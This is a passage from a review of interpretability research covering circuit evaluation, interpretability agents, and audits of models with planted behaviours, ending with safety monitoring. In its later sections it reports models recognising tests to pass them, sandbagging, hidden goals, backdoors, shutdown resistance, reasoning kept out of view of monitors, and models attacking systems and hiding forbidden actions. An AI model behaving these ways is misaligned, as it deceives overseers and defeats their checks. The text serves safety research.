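The published circuit is better supported than most proposed circuits. Wang and colleagues tested what individual heads do, and their account correctly predicted the effect of repeating "Mary". In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery*, circuits found by hand reproduced more of the models' behaviour than automatically found circuits of the same size.

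But using it to grade algorithms is questionable. It fails its own completeness test and omits the MLP blocks. It also includes eight heads that do little for the task until the name movers fail, so an algorithm that measures normal contributions could reasonably leave them out. When Seth and colleagues describe the reference heads, they mention six of the seven classes, omitting the negative name movers. If their 15 heads exclude that class, an algorithm gets no credit for finding heads 10.7 or 11.10, which have the strongest opposing effects in MURANO's results.

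*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites evidence that the circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. Overlap with the circuit is useful for checking that an algorithm can find heads with a known role. It's less useful for ranking algorithms, since a method could lose points for finding something that Wang and colleagues missed. The circuit also causes a problem for tests of AI agents because it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe it when asked.

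### Whether two circuits can both be right

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't decide between them. If a researcher sets B to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network in all such tests.

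Each one-unit circuit is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, but neither fully describes the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough for every possible circuit to be listed, and found several that reproduced the behaviour without error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found alternative groups of sufficient neurons in pretrained language models, more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low.

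In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 1.9% expected for random circuits of these sizes. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

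Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits differ from backup heads because they are all active during normal operation. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the circuits exist. Setting about 96% of the edges to zero shows what a circuit can do alone, but not how much the intact model relies on it. Removing the first circuit also lowers accuracy to about 46%, even though nearly all of the second remains in place. The few shared edges may be essential to both, or the rest of the model may interfere with the second circuit.

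The smallest circuit found has three edges, running from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. It gives the right name 86.7% of the time. This is surprising because 10.7 is a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of any name it attends to. One possible explanation is that the head attends evenly to every token when its queries and keys are cut off from the prompt. "John" occurs twice, so its score would fall more than the score of "Mary". In that case, the isolated circuit would solve the task by a method the intact model doesn't use, since 10.7 normally attends to "Mary".

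The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran another search method from different random starting points. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Choosing the right name is a fairly easy test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI as 79.7%, well below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, probably because the right name had to beat every other token, not just the wrong name.

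Disagreement between circuits matters in practice if companies use circuits to explain their systems to regulators. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of reasonable analysis settings on GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour takes place. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 47.9% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers.

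The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, but this figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely within a 200-edge one overlaps with it by only 5%. The statements about layers may also describe different parts of one process, since the published circuit runs from layer 0 to layer 11. Even so, when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs gave different layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

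Mahale also reports that the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found the opposite on a copying task in Pythia models. Circuits found with common and rare words had different edges, but edges found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. That study changed only the words in the prompts, while Mahale also changed the ablation, the score and the search method. Circuits may therefore be interchangeable when their differences come from the sampled words but not when they come from the analyst's choices.

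Many different IOI circuits can be sufficient under the same stated test. Claiming to have found *the* circuit requires evidence that the intact model uses it and that nothing else does the same job. No published IOI circuit meets that standard. The table lists what each result supports.

| Method | Result | Licensed conclusion | Unlicensed conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching single heads, with other heads frozen | the three name movers lower the logit difference most | their outputs carry information that favours the right name | the model can't answer without them |
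| Attention patterns | 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460 on the right name | the heads attend strongly to that name | they raise its score |
| Output weights | tested names in the top five in 96–100% of cases | the heads tend to copy names they attend to | they copied "Mary" on a given prompt |
| Query patching | −28.9% and −22.8% for two name movers, +4.9% for the third | S-inhibition heads help direct 9.9 and 10.0 | they direct all three in the same way |
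| Mean ablation of the name movers | 3.484 becomes 3.520 | the three heads are not necessary | they do nothing in the intact model |
| Completeness test | circuit and model differ by up to 3.09 | the published circuit omits something | its 26 heads have the wrong roles |
| Edge-attribution searches | 9 or 10 of 15 published heads | automated and manual searches agree on many heads | the other components are errors |
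| Contextual decomposition | 0.894 and 1.000 on faithfulness, no published heads in the top 15 | a large set of components can reproduce the behaviour | the published heads play no part |
| Search with an overlap penalty | two circuits with 100% accuracy and 4.1% overlap | very different circuits can choose the right name | the intact model relies on both |
| Repeating the analysis with other settings | 47.9% early layers, 43.6% late layers | the reported location depends on the analyst's choices | the behaviour has no particular location |

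## Tests of whole toolkits on known and hidden answers

The IOI studies compared methods on a behaviour that many researchers had already examined. A toolkit's value also depends on its user, who chooses the measurements and draws a conclusion from them. Researchers test the toolkit and user together by asking the user either to recover a published finding or to find a behaviour planted in a model. In recent tests, the user is often an AI agent, a language model that chooses experiments, runs them with software and decides what to do next.

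### Explaining the parts of six known circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* took the first approach with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers gave the agent the components of six circuits from earlier papers and asked what each component does, so the agent had to interpret the circuits but not find them.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the published account | Expected score from random matching |
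|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 17% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 14% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 2 | 50% |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 33% |
| Naming an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | 33% |
| Tracking which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 25% |

The agent studied each component separately:

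1. It received logit lens readouts and attention patterns for ten prompts from the task.
2. It wrote down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chose further experiments, using the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. It could write its own prompts for these.
4. It read the results, revised its hypotheses and continued until it was ready to give a final description.

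Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, without running any more experiments. Over three runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component.

Some of its experiments sensibly tested how far a hypothesis generalises. On IOI, for example, it replaced the two people with a company and its client, to check whether a head responds to people or to grammatical roles. It also tried sentences about talking instead of giving.

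To score the descriptions, the researchers had GPT-5 match each one to the closest published description from the same circuit. The score was the share of components that GPT-5 matched to the right group. The last column of the table shows the average score from random guessing, so 60% would be good on IOI but barely better than chance on Greater-Than.

For comparison, a second system gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for a description in a single pass. Both systems came reasonably close to the human explanations, but neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the single-pass system, so its extra experiments had no clear benefit on this measure. They may still have ruled out wrong explanations that the fixed data left open, but a score based only on the final description would not reflect that.

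### Why agreement with a published answer can mislead

The published answer may be doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. In a follow-up check on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the label. The box-tracking task had a similar problem, as several heads didn't consistently match their group's description.

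Careful work can produce labels like these, because a head can follow one pattern on the prompts a paper studied and another elsewhere, as the heads in the HeadVis study did. A scoring system that allows only one description per head can't represent both patterns.

Another problem is that the agent may already know the answer. When the researchers asked Claude to recall the IOI circuit without experiments, it correctly listed the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads by number. It also listed 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate token heads, which the published account doesn't. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's terms, so a reader who saw only those descriptions would have had little reason to suspect memorisation.

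Claude could also guess well on tasks it didn't seem to remember. Without any data, it proposed a procedure for box tracking that was similar to the published one. Researchers have explained only a few circuits in this much detail, and their explanations use similar ideas, such as heads that copy a token or find a repeated one. An informed guess therefore has a fair chance of being right.

To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

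noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Scores on IOI stayed almost the same until α exceeded 0.7, then dropped substantially. The drop is evidence that Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. But the high scores at α = 0.7 are harder to interpret, because Claude might have fallen back on memory or found the original pattern in the noise.

An invented example shows why the second explanation is plausible. Suppose a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.80 and four other tokens 0.05 each. On one prompt, the shuffle might move the 0.80 to "store". With α = 0.7, "Mary" gets 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275 and "store" gets 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.575, so the wrong token has the highest weight. But if every prompt has its own shuffle, the misplaced weight falls on different tokens. Averaged over many prompts, "Mary" gets 0.38 and each of the others about 0.16, so someone who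 compares prompts can still see the pattern.

### Checking groups by swapping heads

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also proposes a measure that needs no human explanation. If two heads really do the same thing, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers swapped the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and separately the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. They then calculated the distance between heads 1 and 2:

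distance = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when a swap leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The results are averages over 40 prompts.

With these distances, one can score any way of dividing the heads into groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

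(b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

If a is 0.10 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.6. A score near 1 means a head is much more interchangeable with its own group than with any other, and a negative score means it fits another group better. The table gives the averages for five tasks.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run | Single pass, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
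| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The published groupings scored higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that the measure detects something real. On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones. The exception was IOI in Pythia-160M, the model with the doubtful "previous-token" head, where score and agreement were almost unrelated. The agent's best run beat the published groupings on three tasks, though picking the best of several runs favours the agent.

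Even the published groups scored no more than 0.21 out of 1. Their heads may be only loosely interchangeable, or the measure may reflect other differences. Two heads in different layers could do the same job but need differently encoded inputs, so a swap would break both. Self-repair could cause the opposite error. If later heads compensate for a swap, the output barely changes, and two heads with different functions look alike. The measure also can't detect a wrong description of a correct group. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

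### Mechanist and the reproduction of 16 claims

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that published the IOI circuit) describes a system that automates more of the research process. One agent proposes hypotheses, another designs and runs experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides what to revise. The agents use a library of 32 methods for analysing models, intervening on them and validating the results, along with a database built from 13,000 studies of how AI models work.

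To test how reliably Mechanist carries out experiments, its developers chose 16 recent papers on nine topics, including reasoning, emotion and safety. They gave it each paper's claim, but not the paper or its code, and it had to design an experiment that could support or contradict the claim. The agent in the six-circuit study had to come up with an explanation instead. Three human experts and two language models scored Mechanist's work on four aspects.

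| Aspect | Examples of what the judges looked for | Mechanist's score from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Data | separate training and test sets, enough examples | 87.2% |
| Design | suitable methods and controls, interventions for causal claims | 83.3% |
| Execution | no unreported switch to a smaller dataset, accurate records | 92.2% |
| Analysis | sound statistics, results that come from actual runs | 86.5% |

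The experts scored Mechanist about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 31% to 38% higher than an earlier system called AI Scientist. They ranked Mechanist first on all nine topics. The language models' scores showed smaller differences and put Mechanist first on only five topics, although their overall ranking matched the experts'. Safety was a relatively weak topic for Mechanist, where the experts gave it 67.4% and Claude Code 48.2%.

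These percentages are grades for the quality of the work, so 87% doesn't mean that 87% of the claims held up. A system could get credit for contradicting the original paper if it gave a plausible reason for the difference. Mechanist's developers ran the comparison, selected the papers and chose the scoring criteria. They attribute AI Scientist's low scores mainly to practical failures, such as missing software and unusual file layouts. Part of the gap therefore reflects each system's ability to work with other people's code rather than its understanding of models.

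One of Mechanist's own investigations, into how models separate facts from other people's beliefs, shows what such a system can produce when no published answer exists. The prompt might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. One question is where the final is, and the other is where James thinks it is.

In Pythia-1B, zeroing one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on the question about James from 0.86 to 0.34 and left accuracy on the factual question at 0.71. Zeroing three other heads reduced factual accuracy from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the question about James to 1.00. Removing random heads had little effect, and the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed. This pattern is close to the double dissociation that neurologists look for. The system interprets it as evidence of separate heads for the two kinds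 of belief.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the first head copies an answer from the prompt and the other three favour what the model learned in training. Without those three, the model might always answer "Los Angeles", which would be right for every question about James and wrong for every factual one. Prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone would help distinguish the two explanations. A system can score well for execution and statistics and still choose the wrong name for what it found.

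### Finding a behaviour that someone has planted

A planted behaviour avoids some of the problems with published findings. The examiner knows the answer because they trained the behaviour into the model, and the toolkit's user can't have read about it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism, after the animals that biologists use to study disease.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites a 2025 test in which Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result shows that the extra access helped, but it can't show how much tools that look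 inside the model contributed, because the successful teams could also search the data for clues.

A later test came closer to separating the two. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read NLA explanations of the model's activations did better than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. This is evidence that reading activations can add something to conversation. It also fits with other tests, which found that NLAs convey the general subject of an activation better than its details. An explanation that mentions an unexpected subject can give the agent a place to start, and the agent can check the details by questioning the model.

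Searching the training data may fail even when an auditor has all of it. In another investigation, Mechanist trained a teacher model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories. It collected the teacher's answers to safety questions, kept only those that a filter judged safe, and trained a student model on them. When tested on laboratory questions with pictures, the student gave unsafe answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the same model without this training and 18.3% for a student that learned from a normal teacher. An auditor who read the student's training data would have found mostly sensible safety advice, assuming the filter worked.

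In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Shone and Dunlap included it in their study of neurons, along with two other kinds of planted behaviour, backdoors and emergent misalignment. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

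Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original version. They used the differences to identify the neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that look for it in the weights. This approach relies on descriptions of the neurons, like those in a neuron catalogue. Descriptions from the original model would be of little use if fine-tuning had given the neurons new functions, but Shone and Dunlap found that it mostly reused functions the neurons already had.

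They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and that adding neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as methods that require training. Neurons are easier to use in an audit than a feature dictionary because they require no additional training or labelled examples. But the comparison requires the weights from both before and after fine-tuning, which a company has for its own model and an outside auditor usually doesn't.

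Shone and Dunlap's study of unlearning shows more clearly why an auditor might need to look inside a model. Unlearning methods train a model to forget dangerous material, in this case text related to a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. A successful method lowers the model's score on that test. But the score would also fall if the model still had the knowledge and had only learned not to show it, so an auditor who only asked test questions could not tell the two cases apart. Most of the methods in the study appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and in the methods that generalised, the mechanism resembled a backdoor.

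In a 2025 auditing game, neither conversation nor simple internal methods could reliably distinguish models that deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging) from models that were simply weak. Additional training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved some of the weak ones, so treating any improvement as proof of sandbagging would produce false positives.

Anthropic's *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) proposes making the model itself part of the toolkit by training it to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. The auditor can then ask the model about its behaviours, but still needs enough access to train it.

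All these tests are limited because a planted behaviour may differ from one that develops during ordinary training. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may leave unusually clear traces, and success in an auditing game would then overestimate a tool's chances on a real problem. A planted goal could also be harder to find if its designers worked to conceal it. Results from real audits are therefore a useful complement, even though nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

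### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

In one of these audits, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

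The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't produce a better one. The main uncertainty is whether the 8% reflects how the model behaves when it doesn't treat the situation as a possible test, since steering can also change behaviour through side effects.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind uses this case to explain its own change of direction, which it announced in December 2025. The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. It now works on specific safety problems and judges methods by whether they help. The team gives several reasons for the change:

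- Recent models show behaviours worth investigating, such as deception and resistance to being shut down, which earlier models didn't.
- Researchers can plant such behaviours in models, so they can test a method against a known answer.
- Feature dictionaries still leave substantial errors, and self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.
- Models increasingly work over many steps and use outside tools, so their behaviour depends on much more than a single prediction.

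The team recommends choosing a proxy task for each project, meaning a measurable task on a current model that stands in for a problem expected in future models. It regrets not doing this for sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team tracked how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, but it was unclear what a given improvement meant for understanding a model. The team learned more from practical tests, such as its comparison of sparse autoencoders with plain probes.

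A proxy task can test an explanation instead of measuring performance. Researchers who think they understand why a model acts deceptively can try to predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop it. If the prediction fails, their explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. But any proxy can be a poor substitute for the real problem. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model openly plans to lie. It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but fail on a model that deceives more carefully.

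The team claims that most additional researchers would achieve more by working on practical tasks. It doesn't say that full reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop attempting it. It does argue that ambitious projects should also be judged by their results on practical tasks, though it expects disagreement on this.

### Anthropic's investigations and monitors

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. A complete account of this kind has proved difficult. The team now prioritises work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research into how models think and generalise.

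Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's work happens only in its activations, developers will need monitors that read activations.

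The other main use is investigating incidents. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what influenced those decisions. They can't rely on the model's own explanation, because the model may have been trying to conceal something. They also have a specific transcript, so they can form a hypothesis with one method and test it with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, checking what the NLA explanations suggested against other interpretability methods and variations of the prompt.

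Monitoring is more demanding because a monitor has to judge large numbers of conversations, and nobody can follow up each one with further experiments. Lindsey considers methods that translate activations into text the most promising for monitoring, and Anthropic already uses them to monitor deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
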